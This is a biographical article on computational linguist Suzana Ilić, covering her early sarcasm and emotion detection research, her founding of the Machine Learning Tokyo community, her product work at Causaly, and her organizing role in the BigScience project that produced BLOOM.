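# Suzana Ilić: from linguistics and Machine Learning Tokyo to the BigScience project

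## From linguistics to machine learning, up to 2018

Suzana Ilić is an Austrian-born computational linguist who co-founded Machine Learning Tokyo (MLT), a volunteer-run nonprofit that teaches machine learning. She later co-chaired the organization working group of BigScience, the open research collaboration that created the language model BLOOM. Ilić came to machine learning from applied linguistics, whereas researchers in the field typically come from computer science. She found the subject hard to learn alone and has since spent much of her career organizing ways for other outsiders to take part.

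Ilić's field is natural language processing (NLP), the use of computers to analyse or produce human language. Most NLP now runs on neural networks, which are programs that turn an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. Each layer contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training compares the program's output with the right answer on many examples and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. A language model here means a neural network that estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the words before it. The text itself supplies the right answers, so people can train a language model on far more text than they could label. Ilić's early papers deal with the shortage of labelled text and ways around it.

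### Training and first posts

According to *Machine Learning Tokyo is democratizing AI*, a 2019 profile on Rakuten Today, the news site of the Japanese internet company Rakuten, Ilić studied applied linguistics as an undergraduate and became interested in using computational methods to understand language. She went on to doctoral research at the University of Innsbruck, which she was still completing in 2019. By then she had lived in Japan for more than three years, so she must have moved there by 2016.

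Ilić's research posts are harder to date. She was a visiting researcher at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo, and two papers from March and April 2018 give the institute as her address. The 2019 profile refers to that post as a past one and describes her as a visiting scientist at RIKEN, a large Japanese research institute. Rakuten Today also mentions work on chatbot systems at Google Japan, without a date. A third paper from 2018 gives an Innsbruck student address, so she published some of her research in these years as a doctoral student and some as a visiting researcher in Tokyo.

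### Why word lists were not enough

Ilić described her change of methods in a podcast interview, transcribed in Weights & Biases' *Suzana Ilić*. The episode, Gradient Dissent's *Suzana Ilić* (2020), came out in September 2020, but her remarks about the age of MLT suggest that it was recorded early that year. During her Master's she studied sentiment and emotion in text with very simple statistical methods. She said these gave some insight into a collection of texts but could not deal with the "metaphors and humor and analogies and irony and sarcasm" that fill language. She began reading about neural networks in about 2016 and wrote her first machine learning code in about 2017. She was attracted to algorithms that learn directly from data, without a researcher supplying the rules or the word list.

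A program that scores sentiment from a word list can misclassify sarcasm, as with "I love waking up at 5 am", an example from Ilić's later paper on sarcasm. In its simplest form, the program gives each positive word +1, each negative word −1 and every other word 0, then adds up the scores. Here "love" scores +1 and the other six words score 0, for a total of +1. The program therefore classifies the sentence as positive, which is wrong if the writer was being sarcastic.

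Some earlier systems looked for a clash between a positive word and a negative situation. Adding a similar rule to the program would catch "I love being ignored", where "love" (+1) and "ignored" (−1) cancel out to zero. It would miss the 5 am sentence, which has no negative word. Readers know that waking up early is unpleasant, but that knowledge is not in the text. Some people do love waking up at 5 am, and their sincere sentence contains the same seven words as the sarcastic one, so any method that uses only those words must return the same answer for both. This limit also applies to neural networks, including the one Ilić later built.

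### Two first attempts

Suzana Ilić's profile on the platform of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, lists four papers, two of them from 2018. In the earlier of those two, *Deep learning for affective computing*, Kratzwald, Ilić and colleagues (2018) set out to recognize emotions such as anger, fear and joy in written English, a finer task than sorting text into positive and negative. Ilić was the corresponding author. Her co-authors Bernhard Kratzwald, Mathias Kraus and Stefan Feuerriegel worked at ETH Zurich, and Helmut Prendinger worked at the National Institute of Informatics.

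The work was limited by a shortage of labelled data, as the six datasets held between 1,207 and 7,902 texts each. To address this, the group first trained a network on about 100,000 tweets labelled positive or negative, then replaced its last layer and trained it further on the small emotion dataset. They called this method sent2affect. They also gave more weight to errors on rare emotions, because otherwise the network mostly guessed the most common one.

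The reported gain of "up to 23.2 %" is a relative improvement in F1, a score that combines precision (the share of flagged texts that were flagged correctly) with recall (the share of texts needing a flag that got one). F1 rose from 35.8 to 44.1 out of 100 on news headlines and from 56.8 to 57.7 on election tweets. Both results came from a network that did not use sent2affect but started with ready-made word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, computed from a large body of text so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. Without these vectors, the same kind of network did worse than older methods on two of the five classification datasets.

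*IIIDYT at SemEval-2018 Task 3* (Marrese-Taylor, Ilic and colleagues, 2018) describes the second attempt, an entry in a competition to detect irony in English tweets. Ilić was one of three equal first authors. The team also used ready-made word vectors, called GloVe, and fed them to a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a text word by word while retaining information about earlier words. On tweets held back from the training data, the system reached an F1 of 0.726, against 0.626 for a simple baseline. But on the official test it scored only 0.29 and came 42nd of 43 teams.

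Its accuracy there was 35%, below the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question. The authors' diagnosis of poor generalization therefore looks incomplete, since a model that has learned nothing useful should score near chance. Their practical lessons were to pre-train on a larger, related body of text and to collect many more tweets that users had labelled themselves, even if the labels were noisy. Later that year, three of them and Ilić tried both.

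### The sarcasm paper

*Deep contextualized word representations for detecting sarcasm and irony* (2018) is Ilić's main research paper from this period. She wrote it with Edison Marrese-Taylor, Jorge Balazs and Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo. It appeared at a workshop on subjectivity, sentiment and social media analysis, according to her publication list in the ACL Anthology (*Suzana Ilic*).

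The new component was ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models), which Peters, Neumann and colleagues had introduced that February in *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018). GloVe stores one vector per word, so "bank" has the same vector whether the sentence is about rivers or loans. ELMo computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the whole sentence, so the vectors for "bank" in those two sentences differ.

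The vectors come from a pair of language models. One runs forwards and estimates the probability of a text as a product of next-word predictions:

p(t₁, …, t_N) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(t_N | t₁, …, t_N₋₁)

The other runs backwards and predicts each word from the words after it. Each direction has two LSTM layers on top of a first layer that builds a word from its characters, so every word ends up with three vectors, h₀, h₁ and h₂. ELMo blends them into one:

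ELMo = γ (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + s₂h₂)

The weights s add up to 1 and γ sets the overall scale; training on the final task determines all four numbers. The blend is useful because, as Peters and colleagues found, the lower LSTM layer carries more information about grammar and the upper one more about which sense of a word is meant.

Ilić and colleagues built their classifier on a ready-trained ELMo, in these steps:

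1. Light cleaning replaces user names and links with generic tokens but leaves capitals, punctuation and word endings alone, since "GREAT" and "great..." may be clues. For the competition tweets it also strips out the hashtags #sarcasm, #irony and #not, which would give the answer away.
2. ELMo turns each word into a vector of 1,024 numbers, starting from its characters. Its own language-model weights stay fixed.
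3. A further LSTM, running in both directions, processes the sequence of vectors.
4. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each position across all the words, which reduces a text of any length to a single vector.
5. Two ordinary layers of 512 units and a final output layer give the verdict, sarcastic or not.

The tests covered seven datasets from Twitter, Reddit and online debates. The best earlier results came from several groups, and the figure for the SemEval tweets came from the winner of the irony competition. Accuracy is the only measure available for all seven datasets.

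| Dataset | Source | Test texts | Best earlier accuracy | ELMo model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2018 | Twitter | 784 | 0.735 | 0.708 |
| Riloff | Twitter | 381 | 0.823 | 0.842 |
| Ptáček | Twitter | 13,717 | 0.864 | 0.876 |
| SC-V1 | Online debates | 400 | 0.632 | 0.646 |
| SC-V2 | Online debates | 939 | 0.729 | 0.748 |
| SARC 2.0 | Reddit | 64,666 | 0.758 | 0.773 |
| SARC 2.0, politics | Reddit | 3,406 | 0.765 | 0.785 |

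The paper therefore claims the best results to date on six of the seven datasets. Its figures support this, but the margins are small. The lead is about six texts out of 400 on SC-V1 and about seven out of 381 on the Riloff tweets. The paper reports no test of statistical significance, and differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the larger datasets are better evidence.

The Reddit scores need to be read differently. The task was to pick the sarcastic one of two comments on the same post, which is easier than judging a comment by itself. The labels came from Reddit users, many of whom end a sarcastic remark with "/s". *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which reuses this dataset, points out that many of the comments make sense only alongside the image or article they discuss. A model that sees only the text could be expected to get those right only by guessing.

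The ELMo model lost on the competition tweets, but the paper reports better precision for it than for the winner, 0.696 against 0.630. This advantage is doubtful. Accuracy, precision and recall together determine what share of the test tweets must be ironic, and for the same 784 tweets, the winner's figures imply about 40% while the ELMo model's imply about 48%. Ilić and colleagues most likely averaged precision and recall over ironic and non-ironic tweets, whereas the competition calculated them for the ironic ones only. This difference does not affect accuracy, on which the winner leads by almost three points. The ELMo model did far better than the group's own spring entry, with 71% against 35%.

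So the advice to pre-train on more text seems to have helped, but the advice to gather more self-labelled tweets did not. The group collected tweets with the hashtags #sarcasm or #irony, plus ordinary tweets for contrast, and added between 8,095 and 36,835 of them to each Twitter dataset. Accuracy fell on all three, from 0.708 to 0.658 for the competition tweets. The group had chosen the additions to match each dataset's topics, so they attributed the drop to the loose labels and concluded that progress might need hand-checked data. This modest negative result is arguably the paper's most useful finding for anyone building such a dataset.

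The experiments do not establish why ELMo helped. Ilić and colleagues credit the character-level input, which preserves capitals, emoticons and hashtags. But ELMo also brought context-dependent vectors and pre-training on some 800 million words of news, and the paper contains no experiment that separates the effects of these three features. News from 2011 is also an unlikely source for learning about emojis. The context and the amount of text may account for most of the improvement.

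Newer language models have replaced ELMo, and they can attempt the task without sarcasm training. Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, directly asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Its accuracy was 0.725 and 0.768 on the two debate collections, compared with 0.646 and 0.748 in 2018, and 0.699 on the competition tweets, compared with 0.708, though the test splits differ. In *RAM-SD*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o compare each tweet with labelled examples and analyse it in several steps. It scored 0.863, compared with 0.640 when asked directly.

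## Building Machine Learning Tokyo, 2017 to 2020

When Ilić started writing machine learning code in 2017, she wanted to do it with people who knew things she did not. Tokyo had several machine learning communities, but she found none where people met to build things. In July 2017, she and Yoovraj Shinde began meeting weekly to write code. *Edge AI*, Machine Learning Tokyo's announcement of a later workshop, lists Shinde as co-founder and an electronics engineer with about eight years in the software industry. He wanted to run machine learning on microcontrollers, the small, cheap computers inside appliances and sensors.

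For about six months the group mostly worked through tutorials. Word spread, and Ilić told Weights & Biases that within a few weeks the group was too large for the co-working space at Yahoo! where it met. The founders then began announcing sessions on Meetup, a website for organizing local events. In May 2019, according to Rakuten Today, MLT qualified for nonprofit status. It is legally an *ippan shadan hōjin*, or general incorporated association. MLT had no full-time employees, and its instructors had jobs elsewhere.

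MLT is separate from ML Collective, a nonprofit for open research collaboration with a similar name and aims. ML Collective's known co-founders are Rosanne Liu and Jason Yosinski. The podcast Super Data Science introduces Yosinski as co-founder and president. Liu, who describes ML Collective's origins in Weights & Biases' *Rosanne Liu — Conducting Fundamental ML Research as a Nonprofit*, started it after failing to find a job with the working environment she wanted. Ilić's guest profile in TWIML's *Exploring Causality and Community with Suzana Ilić* (2020) lists her affiliations as MLT and the company Causaly.

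### Counting the members

MLT grew fast, but membership figures vary by date and source. Rakuten Today put the membership at nearly 4,000 in late 2019. Ilić estimated about 4,500 in the Weights & Biases interview, while the biography published with it gives "more than 3000". *Machine Learning Tokyo* (2020), a Tokyo Speaks podcast episode from March 2020, gives 5,000. *MLT Community Hangout*, Machine Learning Tokyo's announcement of an online gathering that October, gives around 7,000. The same announcement gives 8,000 in *Talks and presentations*, a list on the website of MLT's co-director Alisher Abdulkhaev, so someone probably updated the number later.

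These counts are generous because they include people who signed up once and never came back. According to Machine Learning Tokyo's *MLT Starter Kit* (2019), anyone could become a member by joining the Meetup group or the Slack chat group. Rakuten Today reported a core team of 12 and roughly 50 active contributors, together under 2% of the membership at the time.

On 21 October 2019, Rakuten (2019) announced that MLT had won the Silver Award in its annual technology and innovation awards. Rakuten described MLT as a volunteer-driven nonprofit that had begun as a study group of two. Rakuten had ties to MLT. It had hosted an MLT workshop in November 2018, and the *Edge AI* announcement lists Shinde's employer as the Rakuten Institute of Technology.

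### Learning by writing code

The standard MLT workshop lasted about five hours and had around 50 participants. An instructor first spent up to an hour explaining the model they would build. Then an engineer such as Dimitris Katsios wrote the program from scratch on screen while everyone else typed along, until they had trained the model and could measure its performance. Ilić thought people learned faster this way than by trying to understand finished blocks of code on their own.

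The early workshops were messy because people arrived with different computers, software and skills. After the second or third one, MLT moved to Google Colab, a service that runs code notebooks in a web browser. Participants then needed only a Google account, and instructors no longer had to fix dozens of separate installations.

Early topics came mainly from computer vision. Abdulkhaev's list includes a June 2018 workshop on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. An August workshop covered object detection, which means finding and labelling things in a picture. Machine Learning Tokyo also advertised a workshop on how networks learn, with 60 free seats and a mix of theory and short coding exercises. By May 2019 the group had run more than 50 workshops, study groups and paper readings, according to its *How to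 organize hands-on Deep Learning workshops and paper readings* (2019).

The hardware sessions were less structured. MLT supplied many devices, and 20 to 25 people formed teams, chose their hardware, built something and presented it at the end of the day. The subject was edge AI, which means running models on small devices instead of distant servers. (It appears incorrectly as "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, in the machine-made transcript of the Weights & Biases interview.) At the first of these workshops, teams of three to five heard an introductory talk and then had 90 minutes to plan a project, including whether it was feasible and what it would need, but they didn't build anything.

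MLT also taught mathematics, even though Ilić favoured starting with a project. In 2019 it began remote reading sessions on a book about the mathematics behind machine learning, and more than 1,000 people around the world signed up. Groups met in the San Francisco Bay Area, India and Japan. Participants ranged from complete beginners to people with doctorates in mathematics, so after the reading the experts took questions and tried to explain the concepts.

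In another project, about 12 bilingual engineers worked with a Stanford teaching assistant to translate notes from the university's deep learning course into Japanese. MLT worked in English, which excluded many people in Tokyo. Ilić described two other large communities in Japan, the TensorFlow User Group and one she called Deep Lab, as roughly MLT's size but almost entirely Japanese-speaking. She said the separation bothered her, and she did not claim to have solved it.

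### Two days with the origins-of-life researchers

Ilić particularly liked teaching scientists from other fields. On 17 and 18 June 2019 she helped run a boot camp for beginners at the Tokyo Institute of Technology's Earth-Life Science Institute (ELSI), where astrophysicists, chemists, biologists and planetary scientists study the origins of life. Her fellow organizers were Nicholas Guttenberg and Lana Sinapayen, both of the institute (ELSI, 2019).

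The first day covered vocabulary, project management and critical thinking about machine learning, followed by an exercise on Iris, a standard dataset of flower measurements. On the second day, participants trained a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across an image to detect local patterns such as edges. Machine Learning Tokyo's *ELSI-DL-Bootcamp* (2019) describes the dataset as 405,000 aerial images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each image had red, green, blue and near-infrared values for every pixel, and a label for one of six kinds of land cover, such as trees, water or buildings.

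A geophysicist could immediately see the use of this. But the dataset's images came cleanly labeled and already split into training and test sets, and that preparation can be most of the work in a scientist's own research. The timetable ended with free experimentation and a discussion about the next workshop.

### The farm robot

MLT's agricultural project drew more public attention. In July 2019 members visited Hackerfarm, a community of technologists and farmers in Chiba, east of Tokyo. Machine Learning Tokyo's *Agritech* (2019) describes a team of 15 engineers and its first four projects: data collection, a suspended robot, wild animal detection and urban gardening. Rakuten Today reported on experiments with robots that could move along a suspension system and recognize fruit.

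The published research is more modest. Ilić was the last of seven authors and the corresponding author on *Quantized deep learning models on low-power edge devices for robotic systems* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), which simulated a robot hanging from four cables. Each cable runs over a pulley at the top of a corner pole, and a motor winds it in or lets it out. To move the robot, a controller must work out how far each motor should turn.

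The simulation treats the robot as a single point at position (x, y, z). For a pulley at height H above the corner where x and y are zero, the cable length L follows from Pythagoras:

L² = x² + y² + (H − z)²

The motor must then turn through an angle equal to the change in cable length divided by the pulley's radius. Suppose the frame is 4 metres wide, deep and high, and the robot starts at the top centre. Each cable is √(2² + 2²), or 2.83 metres long. To lower the robot by 1 metre, each cable must reach √(2² + 2² + 1²), or 3 metres. With pulleys of 1 centimetre radius, every motor lets out 17 centimetres of cable in about 2.7 turns.

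Sinha and colleagues used these equations to generate 110,592 examples and trained a neural network to predict the four angles. They then shrank the network by quantization, which stores each weight less precisely, in this case as an 8-bit number. The smaller network took up 65 kilobytes and ran without an internet connection on a microcontroller that cost about $15.

Sinha and colleagues measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in the correct answers that the predictions account for. The full network scored between 0.997 and 0.999 across the four motors, and the microcontroller version scored between 0.973 and 0.976. The unexplained share rose roughly sixteenfold, from about 0.16% to 2.5%, though the team calls this no significant loss. A simple decision tree beat the microcontroller version, scoring 0.990 or better. The team listed decision trees as unsuitable for the microcontroller,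 although they only make a series of comparisons, which such a chip can carry out.

A more basic difficulty is that the equations that generated the training data already give the exact answer, and the microcontroller could have computed it directly. A network becomes useful when the equations stop matching reality, for instance because cables stretch or wind pushes the robot. Sinha and colleagues proposed a feedback loop to correct for this, but left both the loop and the real-world trial for later. The paper is therefore best read as evidence that volunteers could get a trained model onto a very cheap chip, not that the robot worked on a farm. The project's public code last changed on 22 October 2019.

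### Ilić's advice and its limits

Ilić drew on her own career when she advised newcomers, "don't neglect your background". She thought a linguist or hardware engineer should combine machine learning with what they already knew, and should pick one project instead of trying everything. One recruiter in Japan had told her that knowing deep learning was not enough without a specialism, though Ilić added that employers probably still most wanted people who were strong in computer science or mathematics.

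One speaker at an MLT event was a good example of what she meant. The programme in Machine Learning Tokyo's *Women in Machine Learning @Google Japan* includes Tarin Clanuwat, who wrote her doctorate on medieval commentaries on *The Tale of Genji* and was using deep learning to recognize *kuzushiji*, a script found in premodern Japanese texts. A computer scientist could build a similar network, but would need someone like Clanuwat to judge whether it had read the characters correctly.

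Ilić said that people in machine learning undervalued data. She thought many practitioners treated it as a chore before the enjoyable part, training models. Her own sarcasm experiments support this view, since adding thousands of loosely labelled tweets had made the classifier worse.

Ilić's case for diversity also started with data. She told Rakuten Today that people make the data, so it carries bias, and that this is "the best reason for diversity in AI". Her premise is hard to dispute, but her conclusion needs another step, because a varied team can train on the same biased text as a uniform one. Someone on the team has to notice the bias and have the standing to get it fixed. Ilić did not say this, though her wish to involve the community in MLT's decisions suggests a similar view. She also had a more immediate reason to want diversity, having been the only woman at an early deep learning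 workshop with 60 engineers.

### Did it democratize machine learning?

Ilić defined MLT's mission as making machine learning "as accessible as possible to as many people as possible". MLT's record on access is good. Its events were free, much of the code was public, many sessions were online, and people without a powerful computer could follow along in a browser.

Attendance was far below the headline membership, which counted everyone who had ever signed up. The clearest figures come from just after this period. *MLT \_\_init\_\_*, Machine Learning Tokyo's page for its monthly paper discussion, reports 30 to 50 participants per session in 2021, from at least 42 countries. That is a healthy reading group with unusual reach, but about half a percent of the 8,000 members MLT then claimed.

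It is much harder to find out what participants learned. MLT collected feedback and used it to improve the workshops, but it does not appear to have published test results, completion rates or any follow-up of what people did next. More than 1,000 people signed up to read a mathematics book together, but it is unknown how many finished it. The ELSI boot camp would have been a good place to check, since someone could have asked the researchers a year later whether any of them had used a neural network in their work, but there is no sign that anyone asked.

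MLT's boot camp taught working scientists, and the volunteers who built the farm robot were already engineers. Ilić thought people without a mathematical background could contribute, but said they should be able to program a little in Python. MLT probably helped most the people who were like its founders, with technical or academic training in another field and enough English to work in it. This did widen the field, though less than the word "democratizing" suggests.

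At least some volunteers took a project through to a published paper. TWIML's summary of its interview refers to papers at "major ML conferences". Machine Learning Tokyo more exactly describes them as papers at conference workshops, which are smaller meetings attached to the main conference and usually easier to get into.

### Causal claims at Causaly

By October 2020 Ilić was also working at Causaly, a company that uses NLP to help researchers search the biomedical literature. According to TWIML, she was product manager and led the team developing the module that extracted causal claims.

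Take the sentence "Long-term use of prednisone can cause osteoporosis." A program that extracts causal claims has to do three things with it:

1. Recognize that the sentence makes a causal claim at all.
2. Find the two things involved, the drug prednisone and the bone disease osteoporosis.
3. Record the relation and its direction, from prednisone to osteoporosis.

Counting which terms appear together would link the same two words, but it would also link them in "Prednisone did not cause osteoporosis in this group", which denies the claim. Word order doesn't reliably show which is the cause, since "Osteoporosis resulted from long-term prednisone use" puts the effect first. "Patients on prednisone often had osteoporosis" reports only that the two occurred together, so a careful system should not record a cause. Telling these sentences apart depends on grammar and meaning, which is presumably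 why the company wanted a linguist.

Causaly has since advertised a collection of more than 400 million directional relationships, extracted with a precision above 90%. At exactly 90%, about 40 million of them would be wrong. Even a correct extraction shows only that the claim appears in a paper, and a reader still has to judge whether the paper's evidence supports it.

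## Organizing BigScience, 2021 and 2022

MLT had taught people to train small models in a free browser notebook. Ilić's next project dealt with large language models (LLMs), which have far more weights, or parameters, and learn from far more text. OpenAI's GPT-3, which came out in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Only a few organizations could afford to train models on that scale, and most did not release them. According to *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), the research collective EleutherAI was the only non-corporate group outside China developing LLMs before BigScience.

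*Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Ilić and colleagues, 2022) warns that if private labs train large language models and share few details, regulators and the public can respond to harms only after they have happened. Ilić and her co-authors wanted people with legal, ethical and linguistic expertise to take part earlier, while they could still influence the choice of training data and tests. BigScience, which ran from January 2021 to mid-2022, tried to involve them at that stage in developing a model about the size of GPT-3.

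### Who started it

*BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), a case study Ilić co-wrote, traces the project to discussions in late 2020 and early 2021 among Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, Stéphane Requena of GENCI and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS. GENCI and IDRIS are the two French public bodies behind the Jean Zay supercomputer, which had close to 2,700 GPUs, the chips on which researchers train neural networks. The three soon settled on training a model with around 100 billion parameters.

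According to BigScience's *Short history*, researchers from Hugging Face, including Victor Sanh and Yacine Jernite, then teamed up with French academics and companies. In February 2021 they applied for 5 million hours of computing time. If those were GPU hours, the request equalled about 11 weeks of the whole machine's time. The application promised openness, inclusion and responsibility, and GENCI awarded the grant.

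None of these accounts names Ilić among the people who conceived the project or obtained the computer. Wolf became its general chair, and BigScience's *Organization* credits Wolf, Requena and Lavallée with pushing early for an open collaboration modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN. Ilić helped turn a fast-growing list of interested researchers into a working project. Once the list had more than 200 people, the organizers decided to run BigScience as a one-year research workshop.

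### Ilić's two roles

Ilić co-chaired the workshop organization working group with Angela Fan of Meta AI and Matthias Gallé of Naver Labs Europe. Each working group handled one part of BigScience and had one or more chairs. In its list of working groups, BigScience named the three as chairs and described the first public event as still in preparation. This suggests that Ilić was a chair by April 2021, though people kept editing the list afterwards.

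She was also a Technical Program Manager at Hugging Face, a job that involves coordinating several teams' schedules. Her biography in the June 2022 article by Jernite and colleagues gives this title, but her start date is unclear. The case study by Akiki and colleagues mentions two Hugging Face employees who did this job for BigScience, one full-time and one part-time, without naming them. Ilić was almost certainly one of them. The case study, written after BLOOM's release in July 2022, lists her affiliation as MLT, so she may have left Hugging Face by then or preferred to appear under her nonprofit's name.

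The organization group had 16 members, including Wolf. It worked out how to structure the collaboration, planned the live events, set up the website and forum, and sent newsletters. It also invited people to join and talked to public and private providers of computing power.

The organization group also had to find chairs. Participants could propose themselves by adding their names to a shared document. If nobody volunteered, the group approached people with suitable skills. Existing chairs had a say in adding others, and the group voted when a decision was needed. Wolf could ask chairs to step down if they were doing too little. The rules included a warning to candidates to expect "a certain degree of arbitrariness" and an apology in advance.

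The rules also protected the project against volunteers dropping out. If everyone else in a group stopped contributing, its chairs had to produce a minimal version of the work themselves. For the dataset groups, that could mean just collecting text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The dataset would have been worse, but the training run could still have gone ahead.

### Who could join

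BigScience was much more selective than MLT, which anyone could join. Participants filled in a form and signed a code of conduct, and they had to be researchers or have professional expertise relevant to the project's social aspects. According to BigScience's *How to join*, the workshop's organization was "not a good place to learn about AI or find mentors", but beginners could sign up for news of public events. This was quite a change for Ilić, who had spent four years teaching newcomers, but BigScience had little time to train them because its slot on the supercomputer was fixed.

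Within the research world, the organizers tried to reach beyond their own contacts. They approached grassroots groups, national libraries and universities while the project's goals were still open, and told each one where its expertise might fit. The organization group also asked participants what would make it easier for them to serve as chairs. Asking this was more useful than a general call for diversity because chairs had some control over what their groups did.

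More than 1,200 people registered. Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the released work for 365 of them, or about 30%, a far larger share than MLT's active core. The comparison slightly favors BigScience because it screened its applicants. The number of countries represented also depends on who is counted. Hugging Face advertised researchers from more than 70 countries, while the case study found 38 countries of residence among 308 people with a traceable contribution.

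### How the project made decisions

BigScience began with 10 proposed working groups, which reflected the interests of its early members, and grew to 30. To start one, a participant copied a template into the shared list and described what the group would do. Some groups covered steps needed to build the model, BLOOM, such as collecting data or splitting text into units. Others pursued research that the model didn't need, including work on biomedical and historical texts. The organizers wanted participants to advance their own research as well as contribute to the model.

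A decision usually began as a written discussion on the chat service Slack or in the comments on a shared document. Everyone in the project could read most documents, but only members of the relevant group could edit them. The group then tried to reach consensus, which meant addressing every concern raised by people who were directly affected or had relevant expertise. Chairs had to tell other groups about decisions that affected them, and all the chairs held a call every two weeks. Programmers settled many technical questions on GitHub, where they could discuss a change next to the code.

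Communicating in writing first made it easier for people in different time zones to take part, but the organizers still needed live meetings for more delicate points, and no hour suited every continent. Outside the working groups, a committee connected with the Jean Zay supercomputer could veto, by a two-thirds vote, how the project used the machine and what data it put there. The scientific steering committee, which included every participant, could only give advice.

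The ethical charter is the best-documented example of this process. Its drafters alternated between meetings every two weeks and periods of written comment. Engagement increased once they had a first draft to debate. Experts in ethics and law revised the text, and participants adopted the final version through a questionnaire, which allowed less detailed discussion but reached people who had no time for the meetings.

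In its charter, BigScience distinguished intrinsic values, which matter for their own sake, from extrinsic values, which are a means to them. It listed inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility as intrinsic, and working across disciplines as extrinsic, because it served inclusivity and the project could replace it if something else worked better. The drafters left the intrinsic values unranked and borrowed the Confucian idea of harmony, in which different views coexist and their balance depends on the situation. This probably made agreement easier, but it gave little guidance for conflicts between values, such as the later one between openness and responsibility over BLOOM's licence.

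### From the kickoff to Dublin

The launch event took place on 28 April 2021, according to BigScience's *Kick off event April 28th 2021* (2021), though Akiki and colleagues date it to May. The organizers ran the same two-hour programme twice that day, at 10 am Paris time and 1 pm New York time. They streamed it on YouTube and Tencent Meeting, a Chinese service, and took anonymous written questions that viewers could upvote. The project held six such events, including the kickoff and the closing workshop.

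| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | The project begins |
| February 2021 | Founding members apply for time on Jean Zay |
| 28 April 2021 | Online kickoff |
| 30 July 2021 | Episode 1, alongside a European NLP workshop |
| 20 September 2021 | Episode 2, at a conference on language generation |
| 8 December 2021 | Episode 3, a social event at the machine learning conference NeurIPS |
| 11 March 2022 | BLOOM's final training run starts |
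| 27 May 2022 | Closing workshop, at the ACL conference in Dublin |
| 6 July 2022 | The training run ends |
| 12 July 2022 | Hugging Face announces BLOOM |

BigScience's *Episode 2 Sept 20th 2021* (2021) was free to attend and included invited talks from Masakhane, a community working on African languages, and KLUE, a Korean language project. BigScience's *Episode 3 Dec 2021* (2021) required NeurIPS registration, which made it harder for outsiders to attend. At that event, chairs led 30-minute round tables on subjects such as unstable training runs and how to measure a model's carbon footprint.

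ACL is the main annual conference in Ilić's field, NLP. She, Fan, Gallé and Wolf were program chairs of the closing workshop and edited its proceedings, *Proceedings of BigScience Episode #5* (2022). Its 12 papers cover subjects including bias tests in several languages, the carbon footprint of an Arabic model and EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX.

The conference video site Underline also lists Ilić as the speaker for *Large-scale collaborations* (2022), dated the day before the workshop. The site labels it a workshop paper, but the proceedings contain no paper with that title. It is more likely one of the panels the organizers recorded in advance.

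### ROOTS and BLOOM

In 2020 Ilić had complained that people in machine learning undervalued data. BigScience put far more effort into it than usual. ROOTS, its training dataset for BLOOM, contained 1.61 terabytes of text from 498 smaller datasets, in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. MLT, Masakhane and LatinX in AI helped run the hackathons where participants listed possible sources in a shared catalogue. The hackathons and related work by other participants identified 252 sources. Ilić's publication list includes a 2024 paper on the catalogue, written with 17 co-authors.

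The organizers began with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and later broadened the selection. Any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to choose its sources and guide the processing. Fluent speakers also set the filters that removed spam and other text not written "by humans for humans", because a filter designed for English might throw out good text in another language. Still, 38% of ROOTS came from OSCAR, an existing collection of web text, because a model of BLOOM's size needed more text than the participants could gather by hand.

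The 46 languages have very unequal shares of ROOTS. English accounts for about 30%. The 21 Niger-Congo languages, nearly half of the 46, together make up about 0.4 gigabytes, or less than 0.03%. Chitumbuka, a language of southern Africa, has only 170 kilobytes, roughly the length of a short novel. Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) announced that BLOOM could generate text in all 46 languages. Any ability to generate Chitumbuka would have had to come largely from what the model had learned from related languages.

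BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word, like the forward half of ELMo. Its design, the transformer, is newer than ELMo's and lets each position in a text draw directly on all the earlier ones. The final training run lasted 117 days. Hugging Face valued the computing grant at about €3 million.

CNRS, the French national research organization, described BLOOM as "trained 100% openly and transparently" in *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*. This is largely fair of the process and the model, since outsiders could follow the training live and Hugging Face released intermediate versions as well as the finished one. The data was less open, as BigScience could offer direct access to only 223 of the 498 datasets because of licences, privacy risks and agreements with the original owners. Researchers had to apply for access to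 the rest.

At two bytes per parameter, the model's weights alone take up 352 gigabytes, several times the memory of any single GPU of the time. Hugging Face's announcement suggested running the model on eight high-end GPUs and offered an online service to people without them.

Le Scao and colleagues list Ilić among BLOOM's major contributors and under dataset, broader impacts and organization, but not under engineering, architecture or evaluation. This fits the other evidence about what she did.

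### What the licence permits and forbids

BLOOM came with a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which lets anyone who accepts its terms run the model, modify it and share the result. The license forbids using BLOOM to break the law, discriminate, harass people or give medical advice, among other things. According to an article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the list of forbidden uses drew on BLOOM's documentation, participants' opinions, scientific evidence and the EU's planned AI Act.

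The restrictions also apply to models derived from BLOOM. For example, a company that trains BLOOM further on its customer emails and sells the result must impose the same restrictions on its buyers, as SK Telecom's *BigScience RAIL Guide* explains. *From RAIL to Open RAIL* adds that the restrictions do not cover the underlying source code, which had already been released under ordinary open-source terms.

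Many programmers would object that such a licence is not open source, because the standard Open Source Definition does not allow a licence to exclude any field of use, however objectionable. This rule is practical because software often combines hundreds of components, and if each had its own list of forbidden purposes, users would need a lawyer to work out what they could do. ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* lists the later, general version of the licence under "Proprietary Free".

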